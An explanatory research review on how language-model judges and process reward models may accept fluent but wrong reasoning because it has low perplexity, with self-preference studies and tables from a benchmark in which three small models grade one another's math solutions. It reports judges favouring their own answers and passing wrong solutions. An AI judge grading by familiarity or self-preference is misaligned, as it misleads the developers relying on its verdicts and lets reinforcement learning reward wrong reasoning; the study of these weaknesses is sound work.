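# Low perplexity as a false sign of correctness: how fluent wrong reasoning misleads language-model judges

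## Perplexity, language-model judges, and why likely text can be wrong

A language-model judge is a large language model used to grade text, most often text written by another language model. Developers use such judges because human graders are slow and expensive, and because a simple program cannot check an essay, a chat reply or the working of a long calculation against an answer key. The judge grades text with the same network that computes how probable the text is. If its grades rise with those probabilities, it will pass too many wrong solutions in familiar wording and fail too many correct ones in unusual wording.

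Experiments are needed to show whether this effect occurs and how strong it is. It is easy to confuse with harmless effects, so clear definitions are especially important.

### Perplexity

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each point it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Perplexity summarises how well those predictions fit a text that already exists. For a response y of T tokens to a question x, *DiPO* (2026), a paper on reinforcement learning for language models, gives the usual formula:

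perplexity = exp( −(1/T) · Σ log p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁) )

The sum runs over all T tokens, and p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. The part inside the exponential is the log-perplexity, the average surprise per token, measured in natural logarithms. The lowest possible perplexity is 1, which occurs when every token has probability 1. If every token has probability one half, the perplexity is 2, the same as for predicting a fair coin flip at each step.

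The p in the formula is the probability assigned by a particular model, so a text's perplexity depends on which model computes it. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) had judges from four families of downloadable models (Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5) compare chat answers, and recorded the probability that each judge assigned to the first 400 characters of each answer. The average log-probability per token was −0.69 for answers from the judge's own family and −1.38 for answers from the other families, which correspond to perplexities of roughly 2 and 4. No judge read its own output, so belonging to the same family was enough to lower an answer's perplexity.

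Ohi, Kaneko and colleagues (2024) point out in *Likelihood-based Mitigation of Evaluation Bias in Large Language Models* that likelihood also changes with word order and sentence structure, even when the meaning stays the same. In *Rectify Evaluation Preference*, Tian, Lu and colleagues (2025) interpret a solution's perplexity as how far it is from the judge's own way of writing. Low perplexity overlaps with fluency, meaning how smoothly a text reads to a person, but is not the same thing.

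Extremely low perplexity does not indicate quality. *Hacking Generative Perplexity* (Franca and Tong, 2026) examined the practice of rating text generators by the perplexity a scoring model assigns to their output. A generator gets the best rating by emitting the scorer's single most likely sequence every time.

Computing perplexity requires the model's token probabilities, which the companies behind closed models often withhold. Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2025), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, had to leave GPT-4 and GPT-3.5-Turbo out of their perplexity analysis for this reason, and Ohi and colleagues used Llama2-13B's probabilities in place of GPT-3.5's. This is partly why the direct evidence on mathematics comes mostly from open models from 2024 with 7 to 8 billion parameters, which are small and old by the standards of late 2026.

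### Judges, critics and reward models

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) gave the first systematic account of using language models as judges. It described three set-ups. In pairwise comparison, the judge sees a question with two answers and picks the better one or declares a tie. In single-answer grading, it scores one answer. Reference-guided grading adds a reference solution to the prompt. On open-ended chat questions, GPT-4's choices matched human preferences more than 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with each other.

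Results were worse in mathematics, where GPT-4 accepted a wrong answer as correct in 14 of 20 cases (ten questions, each judged with its two answers in both orders). The count fell to 6 when the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning and to 3 when it included a reference solution. The sample is tiny and the model is long out of date. GPT-4 misgraded at least one elementary problem that it could solve when asked separately, because the answers it was grading misled it. So a judge can be able to solve a problem and still misgrade answers to it.

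For mathematics, researchers often want more than a score, so they use a critic that goes through the solution step by step. Tian and colleagues' critic returns a written critique of each step, a verdict of correct or wrong, and the first erroneous step if there is one.

A process reward model, or PRM, returns numbers instead of the prose a critic writes. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, built theirs from an ordinary language model. They replaced the output layer that predicts the next token with a small one that produces a single number, then trained the model to produce a correctness score at the last token of every step. Multiplying the step scores gives a score for the whole solution. *StepWiser* (2025) contrasts PRMs with outcome reward models, which evaluate only the final answer. Like critics, PRMs start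 as networks trained to predict text.

A judge that says only "correct" or "wrong" can go wrong in two ways, and Tian and colleagues keep them apart:

- The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of wrong solutions that the judge accepts as correct.
- The false negative rate (FNR) is the share of correct solutions that the judge rejects as wrong.

Overall accuracy hides the balance between them. A judge that accepts everything has an FPR of 100% and an FNR of 0%, and on a set that is half correct it scores 50%, exactly like a judge that rejects everything. (Subtracting FNR from FPR gives a single number for leniency, the balance indicator.)

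How much these errors matter depends on how the verdicts are used. The mildest use is ranking models, where a biased judge ranks some of them wrongly. Awuni and colleagues found that the make-up of a judging panel changed 18.5% of pairwise outcomes, compared with a panel balanced across model families.

Filtering matters more because errors stay in the data. Zhang and colleagues had a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model check every step in about 860,000 sample solutions. Separately, they estimated each step's soundness by having a model finish the solution from that point several times and counting how often it reached the right answer. They kept only the samples where both methods placed the first error at the same step, which was about 40% of them.

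Judges and process reward models (PRMs) are used most heavily to provide rewards in reinforcement learning. A model produces solutions, a judge or PRM scores them, and training makes the kinds of solutions that score highly more probable. If the judge accepts fluent but wrong reasoning, training makes the model more likely to produce it.

### When a cue is spurious

Low perplexity may well be evidence of correctness. Models learn from text that is mostly right, so true statements should be somewhat more predictable than false ones. *When are likely answers right?* (Zenn and Geiping, 2026) tested this on models from the Qwen and Olmo families with six benchmarks. It used the probability of the whole answer, which, unlike perplexity, is not averaged over the answer's length.

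Across different problems in the same benchmark, answers that a model rated as more probable were often more likely to be correct. This link was strongest on MATH500, a set of competition-style maths problems. But among 32 answers to the same prompt, the correlations between probability and correctness scattered evenly around zero, and their average was positive only on MATH500. In line with this, weighting votes by probability often did worse than a plain majority vote.

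Much of the signal in perplexity therefore seems to separate problems the model can solve from problems it can't. It is much less useful for identifying which of several attempts at one problem is right. Mathematics is the partial exception, so perplexity is not pure noise there.

A higher acceptance rate for predictable solutions is therefore weak evidence that low perplexity misleads a judge. Suppose that 80 of 100 low-perplexity solutions are correct, but only 50 of 100 high-perplexity ones are. A judge with an FPR of 20% and an FNR of 10% in both groups accepts 76 of the low-perplexity solutions and 55 of the others. Acceptance differs by 21 percentage points, even though perplexity matters only through its association with correctness. If the FPR were instead 50% for low-perplexity solutions and 20% for the others, the judge would be accepting wrong solutions more often when they were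 predictable.

The definition of a spurious cue makes this exact. Write V for the verdict, C for the actual correctness of the solution, and X for some feature of the solution or its presentation. X is a spurious cue for a judge if, for at least one value of C, there are two values x and x′ such that

P(V = accept | C, X = x) ≠ P(V = accept | C, X = x′)

To test whether a judge is biased by a feature X, one separates the correct solutions from the wrong ones and checks whether the verdicts still vary with X within either group. In low-perplexity bias, X is the solution's perplexity under the judge, and acceptance rises as perplexity falls. The result is a higher FPR among the more predictable wrong solutions, a lower FNR among the more predictable correct ones, or both.

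No fact settles whether a chat answer is correct, so researchers use human judgement in place of C. Ohi and colleagues subtract the human score from the model's score and check whether the difference rises with likelihood. Wataoka and colleagues use equal opportunity, a condition from research on algorithmic fairness that requires a classifier to recognise positive cases equally well in every group. Both methods depend on the quality of the human ratings.

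Labels are the clearest example because an experimenter can change them without changing the text. *The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026) attached made-up dates and authorship labels to pairs of answers. GPT-4o picked the first answer 18 percentage points more often when it was labeled "expert" and the second "unknown" than when the labels were swapped. The judges seldom mentioned the labels in their written reasons, so reading a judge's explanation is a poor way to find out what influenced its choice.

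Researchers cannot simply swap perplexity between two solutions, because changing it means changing the text or the model. A changed text may also differ in other ways that could legitimately affect a judge's evaluation.

A judge that cannot verify a solution might reasonably rely on whatever weak evidence it has. If perplexity is weakly informative, relying on it will produce the same pattern that the definition picks out. Calling that pattern a bias describes where the errors fall, but doesn't show that the judge could have done better with the information it had.

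The other complication is whether a solution with the right final answer but faulty reasoning counts as correct. For *ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), human experts marked the first error in 3,400 model-written solutions. Among solutions with the right final answer, the share with a faulty step was 3.5% for grade-school problems, 18.8% for the MATH benchmark, and 32.2% and 51.8% for the two olympiad-level sets. Holding the final answer fixed in an experiment therefore doesn't hold the reasoning fixed. A judge that rejects a right answer for its faulty reasoning is mistaken if only the final answer counts, but correct if the reasoning must also be sound.

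### How one false step disappears into an average

*ProcessBench* prints in full a solution that contains a fluent mistake. The task is to find a whole number n between 0 and 180 such that cos n° = cos 568°. Qwen2-7B-Instruct, a small open model, began by correctly subtracting 360° to get cos 208°. It then cited the symmetry of the cosine to claim that cos θ = cos(180° − θ), when the true identity is cos θ = −cos(180° − θ). After correctly noting that the cosine is an even function, it reached cos 28°. The correct answer is 152. The false identity looks like a standard one and is surrounded by standard textbook phrasing.

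Perplexity handles such a case badly because it averages over all the tokens. In a wrong solution of 200 tokens, for example, the model might give 199 tokens a probability of 0.95 each and the token containing the false step a probability of 0.01. In a correct solution with unfamiliar wording, it might give every token a probability of 0.80. The figures below are invented to show the arithmetic.

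| Solution | Token probabilities | Log-perplexity | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong, 200 tokens | 199 at 0.95, one at 0.01 | 0.074 | 1.08 |
| The same without the false step | 200 at 0.95 | 0.051 | 1.05 |
| Correct, unfamiliar wording | all at 0.80 | 0.223 | 1.25 |
| Wrong, only 20 tokens | 19 at 0.95, one at 0.01 | 0.279 | 1.32 |

The false step barely raises the long solution's perplexity. It would reach the correct solution's 1.25 only if the model gave the false token a probability of about one in a quadrillion. In the 20-token version, the same error raises perplexity noticeably. A single error therefore affects the average least in long solutions, which harder problems tend to need.

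The assumed probability of 0.01 is generous, because a judge prone to the same mistake may give the false identity a high probability. Qwen2-7B-Instruct, after all, produced that identity itself. With a high probability, the mistake would cause no spike in surprisal for the other tokens to average out.

However, the judge does not work from the average. Any spike in surprisal occurs at a particular token, and a critic or process reward model (PRM) that examines each step could in principle respond to it. Averaging explains why text with low perplexity can still contain errors, but it does not show that any judge grades by perplexity.

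### A theorem about confident models

Veličković, Barbero and colleagues (2026) gave a proof of the averaging problem in *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong*. They used a task with clear right and wrong answers, in which the model receives a string of bits and a stop symbol, such as 01010|, and has to reproduce the string exactly.

Suppose a model can copy every prefix of some infinite bitstring α, always giving the correct bit a probability of at least 1 − γ, where γ is below one half. Then for any ε > 0 and every sufficiently large N, there is an N-bit string β that the model copies incorrectly even though its log-perplexity on β is below −log(1 − γ) + ε. With γ = 0.01, this bound is about 0.01 + ε. If the model copies α with complete certainty, the log-perplexity of the miscopied strings approaches zero as they get longer.

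The proof is short:

1. Take a long stretch of α and flip a single bit to get β. The two inputs now differ in only one position out of N.
2. A continuity theorem that Pasten and colleagues proved in 2025 covers this situation. For a broad class of Transformers (the architecture behind nearly all current language models), inputs that differ in a small enough fraction of positions and end in the same symbol lead to almost the same output probabilities.
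3. So on receiving β the model still gives each bit of α more than half the probability. If it always emits the most probable bit, it writes out α, which is wrong at the flipped position.
4. The flipped bit does incur a penalty in the log-perplexity. But that penalty has an upper limit, because the computation never lets a probability reach zero, and dividing it by N makes it vanish.

The low-perplexity text here is β, the correct answer. The model predicts β with almost no average surprise but still outputs something else.

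This was tested on a small Transformer trained to copy and on Gemma 3 4B, an open Google model with about four billion parameters. The tests compared a string of zeros with the same string ending in a one. As the strings grew longer, the gap between their log-perplexities shrank, while the probability of copying the second string correctly fell sharply. The trends hold for Gemma, though its curves are noisy because the model sometimes predicted a line break or the end of its turn too early. The strict argument assumes that the model always outputs its most likely next token. With random sampling, the argument holds only if the model is confident enough, and the string long enough, for stray errors to be unlikely.

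A further part of the paper drops long strings and looks at confidence. Imagine a model that answers yes-or-no questions with accuracy a, and always gives its chosen answer the same probability 1 − γ. Its log-perplexity on the true answers is

log-perplexity = −a · log(1 − γ) − (1 − a) · log γ

This gives 0.61 for a model with accuracy 0.7 and confidence 0.7, and 0.93 for a model with accuracy 0.8 and confidence 0.99. The more accurate model has the worse perplexity because the logarithm heavily penalizes confident mistakes. At 0.99 confidence, it would need an accuracy of about 0.87 to match the first model's perplexity.

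Veličković and colleagues found something similar in practice when they saved snapshots of a model during training on parity, the task of deciding whether a bitstring contains an odd number of ones. On strings of the length used in training, lower perplexity was closely associated with better performance (a correlation of −0.94). On strings of 128 bits, eight times the longest in training, the correlation became positive, and the most accurate snapshot had one of the highest perplexities.

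All of this concerns choosing between models by their perplexity on known right answers, with no judge and no solution to grade. Two points still apply to judging. One decisive token hardly changes the average over a long text, and perplexity mixes confidence with correctness, which don't always go together. The theorem gives no reason to believe that a judge's verdict follows perplexity.

### Why a judge might lean on perplexity

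Three explanations are in circulation. All of them are hypotheses, and they do not exclude one another.

The oldest explanation concerns training. Ohi and colleagues thought it plausible that a model trained to maximise the likelihood of text would also let likelihood influence its scores. Wataoka and colleagues add that the model seldom met high-perplexity kinds of text in training, so such text may come from subjects the judge does not understand well. But they also point out that GPT-4, which knows a great deal, favoured its own answers the most of the eight judges they tested. In the cases they inspected, the preference often depended on style, such as whether an answer set out its premises first, and neither answer had a clear factual error, so ignorance of the subject cannot fully explain the preference.

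A closely related explanation is that the same weights both assign probabilities to text and produce the verdict. *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (2025) suggests that judges, being language models, in effect score quality by likelihood per token. The most direct support comes from Awuni and colleagues, who found that judges favoured answers from their own model family. The estimated effect shrank by 61% when the analysis controlled for the probability the judge assigned to each answer. They present this as a description and rightly make no causal claim, because models from one family share training data and stylistic habits, which could raise both an answer's likelihood and the judge's preference for it.

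According to the third explanation, a judge grades a solution on its merits if it can work out the problem, and otherwise falls back on perplexity, or how natural the solution looks. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) found that judges keep favouring their own wrong answers particularly on problems they solve poorly, and that longer reasoning before the verdict reduces this bias. This evidence is indirect, because it concerns who wrote the answer, and extending it to perplexity is an inference.

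A judge may fall back on fluency whenever it doesn't solve the problem while grading, even if it could. That would explain why GPT-4 failed as a judge on a problem it could solve. The drop from 14 failures to 6 when the prompt asked for reasoning also supports this explanation.

Zenn and Geiping found that the link between probability and correctness weakens as a model's accuracy falls. They measured this on models' own answers, so the finding may not apply to a judge reading answers it didn't write. If it does apply, and the fallback account is right, judges would rely on likelihood most where it is least informative.

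Language-model judges can strongly prefer text with higher perplexity, so familiarity does not explain every strong preference. In *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), a panel of judges compared short stories from reasoning models with stories from ordinary ones. The panel preferred the reasoning model's story in 59 of 60 pairs, while human readers were far more divided. The favoured stories had the higher perplexity under Llama 3.1 70B, one of the judges on the panel. Fiction has no right answer, so this result does not bear directly on mathematics.

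The explanations also make different predictions. If shared weights are the cause, verdicts should track the judge's own perplexity more closely than an unrelated model's, even on easy problems. If perplexity is only a fallback, verdicts should depend on it less when the judge has actually worked through the problem.

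## Chat answers: judges compared with people at equal perplexity

The perplexity explanation grew out of research on self-preference, a judge's tendency to favour its own answers. Zheng and colleagues had reported preliminary signs of this in 2023. Perplexity could explain how this happens even though nobody tells the judge which answer is its own. A model can usually predict its own output easily, so a judge that favoured predictable text would favour its own answers without recognising them.

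Wataoka and colleagues tested this idea on chat answers in a 2024 paper, revised in 2025. Their work built on three other papers from the first half of 2024.

### Likelihood, familiarity and self-recognition

Ohi and colleagues had language models score two kinds of short text: English sentences describing structured data, and corrections of ungrammatical sentences. They measured bias as the rank correlation between a text's likelihood and how far the model's score exceeded the human score, so 0 means no bias and 1 is the maximum. GPT-3.5's bias was 0.38 on the data descriptions and 0.43 on the corrections, while Llama2-13B's was 0.17 and 0.21. On the data descriptions, GPT-3.5's bias was weakest when it graded fluency (0.26) and strongest when it graded relevance (0.43), which should depend less on how probable the wording is. Ohi and colleagues suggested that likelihood might also explain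 why judges favour their own answers, but left that for later work.

Stureborg, Alikaniotis and Suhara (2024) found a similar pattern in *Large Language Models are Inconsistent and Biased Evaluators*, which compared GPT-4's ratings of news summaries with expert ratings of the same summaries. Summaries that GPT-4 rated 5 out of 5 for coherence had an average perplexity of 5.34, while those it rated 2 averaged 8.15. For the experts, the averages were 6.36 and 6.80, so their ratings hardly depended on perplexity. Stureborg and colleagues called GPT-4's tendency to rate low-perplexity summaries higher familiarity bias. They measured perplexity with an older OpenAI model, text-davinci-003, not GPT-4.

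GPT-4's marks also fell as the perplexity of the source article rose, even though it was grading only the summary. The experts' marks didn't fall, as they should have if unpredictable articles were simply harder to summarise well.

*LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024) proposes a rival explanation, that judges favour their own text because they can recognise it. With no special training, GPT-4 distinguished its own news summaries from those of people and two other models with 73.5% accuracy. The researchers then fine-tuned GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to get better or worse at this task. Self-preference rose roughly in line with recognition, and models fine-tuned on unrelated tasks, such as counting vowels, followed the same trend.

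Panickssery and colleagues called this evidence for a causal link, not proof of one. They also had no measure of which summaries were better. In *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) re-ran the summary tests with other models' equally poor summaries as a control, and the surplus for GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 disappeared. Perplexity could also explain both of Panickssery and colleagues' measurements, if a model is more likely both to recognise and to choose text that it finds predictable.

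### Scoring self-preference against human votes

Wataoka and colleagues measured self-preference against human judgement using 33,000 dialogues from Chatbot Arena, a site where people put a question to two unnamed models and vote for the better answer or a tie. They chose eight judges whose own answers were in the data: GPT-4, GPT-3.5-Turbo and six small open models from 2023 (Vicuna-7b and 13b, Koala-13b, oasst-pythia-12b, dolly-v2-12b and stablelm-tuned-alpha-7b).

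Each judge wrote a short explanation and then a verdict. The score for answer A was the probability of the verdict "A" divided by the combined probability of "A" and "B". Judges often favour whichever answer comes first, so the researchers showed every judge each pair in both orders and averaged the two scores. They dropped cases where the judge did not follow the required format.

The bias metric applies equal opportunity to these verdicts. It subtracts one agreement rate from another:

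bias = P(judge picks its own answer | voter picks it too) − P(judge picks the rival answer | voter picks it too)

The first term is how often the judge agrees with voters who preferred its own answer, and the second is how often it agrees with voters who preferred the other model's answer. A value of 0 means the two rates are equal, and a negative value means the judge agrees less often when voters preferred its own answer.

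GPT-4 had the largest bias of the eight. Its counts were as follows.

| | GPT-4 chose its own answer | GPT-4 chose the other answer |
|---|---|---|
| Voter preferred GPT-4's answer | 1,852 | 108 |
| Voter preferred the other answer | 160 | 118 |

GPT-4 agreed with 1,852 of the 1,960 voters who preferred its answer, a rate of 0.945. It agreed with 118 of the 278 who preferred the other answer, a rate of 0.424 (the paper rounds it to 0.425). The difference is 0.520. In one disagreement, a user asked for a list of blue items. GPT-3.5-Turbo gave one, while GPT-4 began by explaining that it couldn't see physical objects. The voter preferred the plain list, but GPT-4 preferred its own answer.

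Vicuna-13b and Koala-13b also showed marked self-preference. The other judges were close to zero, with slightly negative values for oasst-pythia, dolly and stablelm.

Much of the 0.520 bias score comes from how often GPT-4's answers won. Voters preferred them in 87.6% of these pairs, and GPT-4 as judge preferred them in 89.9%, only 2.3 percentage points more. A judge that disagreed with voters just as often (268 times), but with 134 disagreements in each direction, would choose GPT-4's answers exactly as often as the voters did. Its agreement rates would be 1,826/1,960 and 144/278, which still gives a bias score of 0.414, because 134 disagreements are a much larger share of 278 pairs than of 1,960.

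The metric does measure a real unfairness to rival models. When people preferred a rival's answer to GPT-4's, GPT-4 as judge still chose its own answer 58% of the time. But the metric is a poor guide to how much a judge favours itself overall, and a poor basis for ranking judges whose answers differ in quality. The negative values for three of the weaker open models could come from the same effect in reverse, if voters seldom preferred their answers.

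Two later papers measured self-preference in ways that avoid this problem. *Beyond the Surface* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) takes the share of pairs in which a judge prefers its own answer and subtracts the share in which a "gold" panel of three other models prefers that answer. (The same calculation with the voters in place of the panel gives the 2.3 points above for GPT-4.) Among the Qwen2.5 chat models, the difference was 41.7 points for the smallest, which has half a billion parameters, and 2.1 points for the 14-billion-parameter version. The panel is a substitute for people, and it agreed with human annotators on 74 of 100 sample pairs.

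Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, also used human ratings but criticised earlier comparisons for ignoring consistent differences between graders, such as leniency. Leniency matters less when a judge chooses between two answers, as in the Arena study, but judges can also differ in how strongly they react to quality. Their regression therefore gave each judge its own baseline and its own sensitivity to the human score, then tested whether the judge scored its own answers higher than these predicted. Across 5,364 answers from nine models, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did, while Llama 3 8B scored its own answers lower. Self-preference in strong judges therefore remains after correcting for these differences, although the regression did not include perplexity.

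### The perplexity test

Having measured self-preference, Wataoka and colleagues tried to find out whether perplexity could account for it. The test had four steps:

1. Compute the perplexity of both answers under the judge, given the user's question, and subtract one from the other.
2. Sort the pairs into bins by the size of this difference.
3. In each bin, compare how often the judge picked answer A with how often human voters did.
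4. Split the pairs into those where the judge wrote one of the answers and those where it wrote neither, and compare the judge's choices at the same perplexity difference.

Low-perplexity answers may really be better, so Step 3 uses the human win rate to account for this. A judge's choices are suspicious only if they change more than the voters' from bin to bin.

Step 4 separates the effect of perplexity from the effect of authorship. If judges favoured their own answers for some reason other than perplexity, they should still pick their own answers more often than other models' answers when the perplexity difference is the same.

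The researchers ran the test on the six open models, without GPT-4 and GPT-3.5-Turbo. Most of the six picked the lower-perplexity answer clearly more often. The paper's text lists stablelm as the only exception, but a figure caption also lists dolly. The tendency was stronger in both Vicunas, Koala and oasst-pythia than among voters.

When the answers were split by authorship, the two sets of win rates were similar for every judge except dolly and stablelm. All the models had lower average perplexity on their own answers than on other models'. Wataoka and colleagues concluded that self-preference may arise only because a model's own text is familiar to it.

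They then added Llama 2 and Llama 3 models to include stronger judges. These models, including Llama 3.1, also favored low-perplexity answers more than the human voters did. But Chatbot Arena had no human votes on answers written by these models, so they could judge only other models' answers. The added test is therefore evidence of a low-perplexity bias in newer judges, but it can't show that this bias explains their self-preference.

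### What a steeper curve can mean

The comparison is observational because the researchers sorted existing answers by perplexity without changing their perplexity. A judge's choices could therefore follow perplexity more closely than the voters' choices do for reasons unrelated to perplexity.

One objection is that people vote carelessly. Suppose answer A, which has the lower perplexity, is better in 80% of the pairs in some bin. Voters who identify the better answer 70% of the time will pick A in 62% of those pairs, and a judge that identifies it 90% of the time will pick A in 74%. The judge will then look biased towards low perplexity even though it responds only to quality. Vicuna-7b is unlikely to have been a better grader than the voters, but the objection is stronger for the Llama 3 models.

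Perplexity may also stand in for some other feature of an answer. *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments* (2025) compares the verdicts of seven judges, from Llama 3.1 8B to GPT-4.1, with human verdicts on Chatbot Arena. For all seven, the gap between judge and voters was related to an answer's length, creativity, use of bold text and sentiment. Some of these probably affect perplexity as well, since a formatted list is easy to predict. Binning by perplexity alone cannot separate a preference for predictable text from a preference for lists.

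The results for oasst-pythia also fit the theory badly. Its own answers were more predictable to it, and it favoured predictable answers more than people did, so it should have favoured itself, but its measured self-preference was slightly negative. The effect of win rates on the metric might explain this, but the same effect could then distort the results for all the other judges, which weakens the argument about them too.

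The absence of GPT-4 from the perplexity test is a bigger gap, because GPT-4 had the largest measured self-preference of any judge. Applying the perplexity explanation to it means extrapolating from much weaker models.

The study's main limitation as evidence about wrong solutions is that human votes measure preference rather than correctness. People can prefer a friendly answer that is false. When a judge picks the more predictable answer and the voter picks the other, we can't tell from the data whether the judge made a mistake, and a disagreement about tone counts as much as one about facts. The study therefore supports the claim that judges favor low-perplexity answers more than people do, but it provides little evidence about false positives in mathematics.

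### Newer judges and tighter controls

Awuni and colleagues studied chat answers using judges that included models of up to 72 billion parameters. A model family's answers got 6.7 percentage points more support from a judge in the same family than from the other judges. To check whether quality explained this, two human annotators compared pairs of answers without knowing which model had written each one, and they agreed on a winner in 248 pairs. Adding their verdicts to the analysis left the family effect about the same (a coefficient of 0.382, against 0.370 without them), so the judges were not just rewarding answers that people also preferred. However, the annotators agreed with each other only moderately and may have missed small differences in quality.

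Likelihood still predicted the judges' choices after controls for answer length and quality (estimated from the panel's own votes). This result, from more capable models and with more controls, supports the link Wataoka and colleagues proposed. The stronger claim, that perplexity is the essence of self-preference, has less support. Awuni and colleagues found that the family effect shrank but remained after they adjusted for likelihood, and *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) reports self-preference even among the lowest-perplexity answers on two of three benchmarks.

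Other experiments change the text instead of adjusting for perplexity afterwards. Chen and colleagues had DeepSeek-V3 rewrite both answers in the same "attractive" style. This cut the excess preference of Llama-3.1-8B (the version without chat training) for its own answers from 18.7 to 7.2 points. *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation* (2025) reports that replacing two words with synonyms made judges worse at recognising their own answers and less likely to prefer their own wrong ones. Both results fit the perplexity account, because the changes should make a judge's own text less predictable to it, but they fit Panickssery and colleagues' recognition account equally well. Replacing two words also barely changes a long answer's perplexity, unless the synonyms are very unusual.

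Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, removed differences in wording by having ten recent models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, each choose 20 story ingredients from the same 200 ready-made sentences. The models then rated the selections without knowing who had made them. Seven of the ten rated their own selections higher on average. But most judges gave good selections high ratings, and after controlling for this and for each judge's strictness, the study found no general self-preference among the eight judges whose ratings varied enough to be useful.

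This would be expected if ordinary self-preference depends on wording, possibly because of perplexity. Chae and colleagues instead favour the view that much of the self-preference in earlier studies was a measurement artefact. Their second experiment is harder to explain by perplexity alone. Judges rated a selection 0.29 to 0.57 points higher on a seven-point scale when it was labelled as their own rather than another model's, regardless of its true source. The selection was identical under both labels, so the predictability of its wording cannot explain the higher rating.

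## Math solutions: three models judge each other's work

Studies of chat answers have to compare a judge with voters. Mathematics has answer keys, so researchers can count the judge's actual mistakes. The most direct test of low-perplexity bias in mathematics comes from Tian and colleagues, who released their paper in November 2025 and published it in the proceedings of AAAI, a large AI conference, in March 2026. They had three small open models from 2024 grade one another's solutions, then checked whether the verdicts followed perplexity. (The paper goes on to a training method meant to remove the bias.)

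### Building the benchmark

Tian and colleagues wanted sets of solutions that differed in their reasoning and wording but not in the problem or the final answer. They called the result the One-to-many Problem-Solution benchmark, or OPS, and built it as follows:

1. Qwen2-7B-Instruct, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral-7B each worked through problems from the test set of MATH, writing out their reasoning. The sampling was somewhat random (a temperature of 0.7), so the wording varied.
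2. The researchers labelled a solution correct if its final answer matched the answer key, and wrong if it didn't.
3. They scored every solution with Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B, a process reward model (PRM), and threw out those where the PRM's verdict contradicted the label.
4. They grouped the remaining solutions into triples. A triple has one solution from each model to the same problem, and all three reach the same final answer, so a whole triple is either correct or wrong.
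5. They kept equal numbers of correct and wrong triples.

This left 630 solutions by each model, 315 of them wrong, and 1,890 in total.

A judge could fairly reject a solution that reaches the right answer by faulty reasoning, and the PRM filter should remove many of these. But the PRM is also a language model and may share the bias under study. If it does, it would have accepted some wrong solutions because they were predictable and rejected some correct ones because they were unpredictable. The filter would have removed both kinds, so OPS would understate the bias.

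Matching the final answers also means that judges probably accept more wrong solutions here than they would in an ordinary sample. In a wrong triple, three models independently reached the same wrong answer. This would be unlikely if they made mistakes at random, so these problems probably lead many models to the same mistake. The same three models also serve as the judges, so every wrong answer a judge sees in OPS is one it has given itself at least once.

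### The balance indicator in counts

Each model then graded all 1,890 solutions. Tian and colleagues measured leniency with the balance indicator (BI), the FPR minus the FNR. It runs from −1, for a judge that rejects everything, to 1, for a judge that accepts everything. They report it multiplied by 100.

When Qwen2 judged its own solutions, it accepted 228 of the 315 wrong ones (an FPR of 72.38%) and rejected 20 of the 315 correct ones (an FNR of 6.35%). The difference between the two rates is a BI of 66.03. When it judged Mistral's solutions, which address the same problems and end in the same answers, it accepted 105 of the 315 wrong ones (33.33%) and rejected 97 of the 315 correct ones (30.79%), for a BI of 2.54.

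A perfect judge would have a BI of zero, but so would one that tossed a coin, so accuracy needs its own column. On a set where half the solutions are wrong, the BI depends only on the overall acceptance rate (it is twice the rate, minus one). Qwen2 accepted 523 of its own 630 solutions and 323 of Mistral's.

| Judge | Author | Wrong solutions accepted | Correct solutions rejected | BI | Accuracy |
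|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2 | Qwen2 | 228 (72.38%) | 20 (6.35%) | 66.03 | 60.63% |
| Qwen2 | Llama 3.1 | 163 (51.75%) | 54 (17.14%) | 34.60 | 65.56% |
| Qwen2 | Mistral | 105 (33.33%) | 97 (30.79%) | 2.54 | 67.94% |
| Llama 3.1 | Llama 3.1 | 141 (44.76%) | 85 (26.98%) | 17.78 | 64.13% |
| Llama 3.1 | Qwen2 | 136 (43.17%) | 83 (26.35%) | 16.83 | 65.24% |
| Llama 3.1 | Mistral | 69 (21.90%) | 165 (52.38%) | −30.48 | 62.86% |
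| Mistral | Mistral | 287 (91.11%) | 16 (5.08%) | 86.03 | 51.90% |
| Mistral | Llama 3.1 | 277 (87.94%) | 21 (6.67%) | 81.27 | 52.70% |
| Mistral | Qwen2 | 286 (90.79%) | 13 (4.13%) | 86.67 | 52.54% |

None of the three models is a good judge. The best accuracy in the table is 68%, where guessing would get 50%, and Mistral barely beats guessing because it accepts almost every solution.

### Do the judges favour their own solutions?

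Tian and colleagues conclude that each model tends to have a higher BI on its own solutions, and that its BI drops substantially on other models' solutions. They cite one comparison per judge: 66.03 against 2.54 for Qwen2, 17.78 against −30.48 for Llama 3.1, and 86.03 against 81.27 for Mistral. The first number is the judge's BI on its own solutions, and the second is the lower of its two scores on other models' solutions.

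Only Qwen2 was clearly more lenient with itself than with both of the other models. Llama 3.1 treated Qwen2's solutions almost exactly like its own (16.83 against 17.78, a net difference of three solutions), and Mistral's BI was slightly higher on Qwen2's solutions than on its own, by a net two solutions. The three large gaps in the table are Qwen2's two and the one between Llama 3.1's scores on its own solutions and on Mistral's. Two of these gaps involve Mistral's solutions, which could simply be easier to reject.

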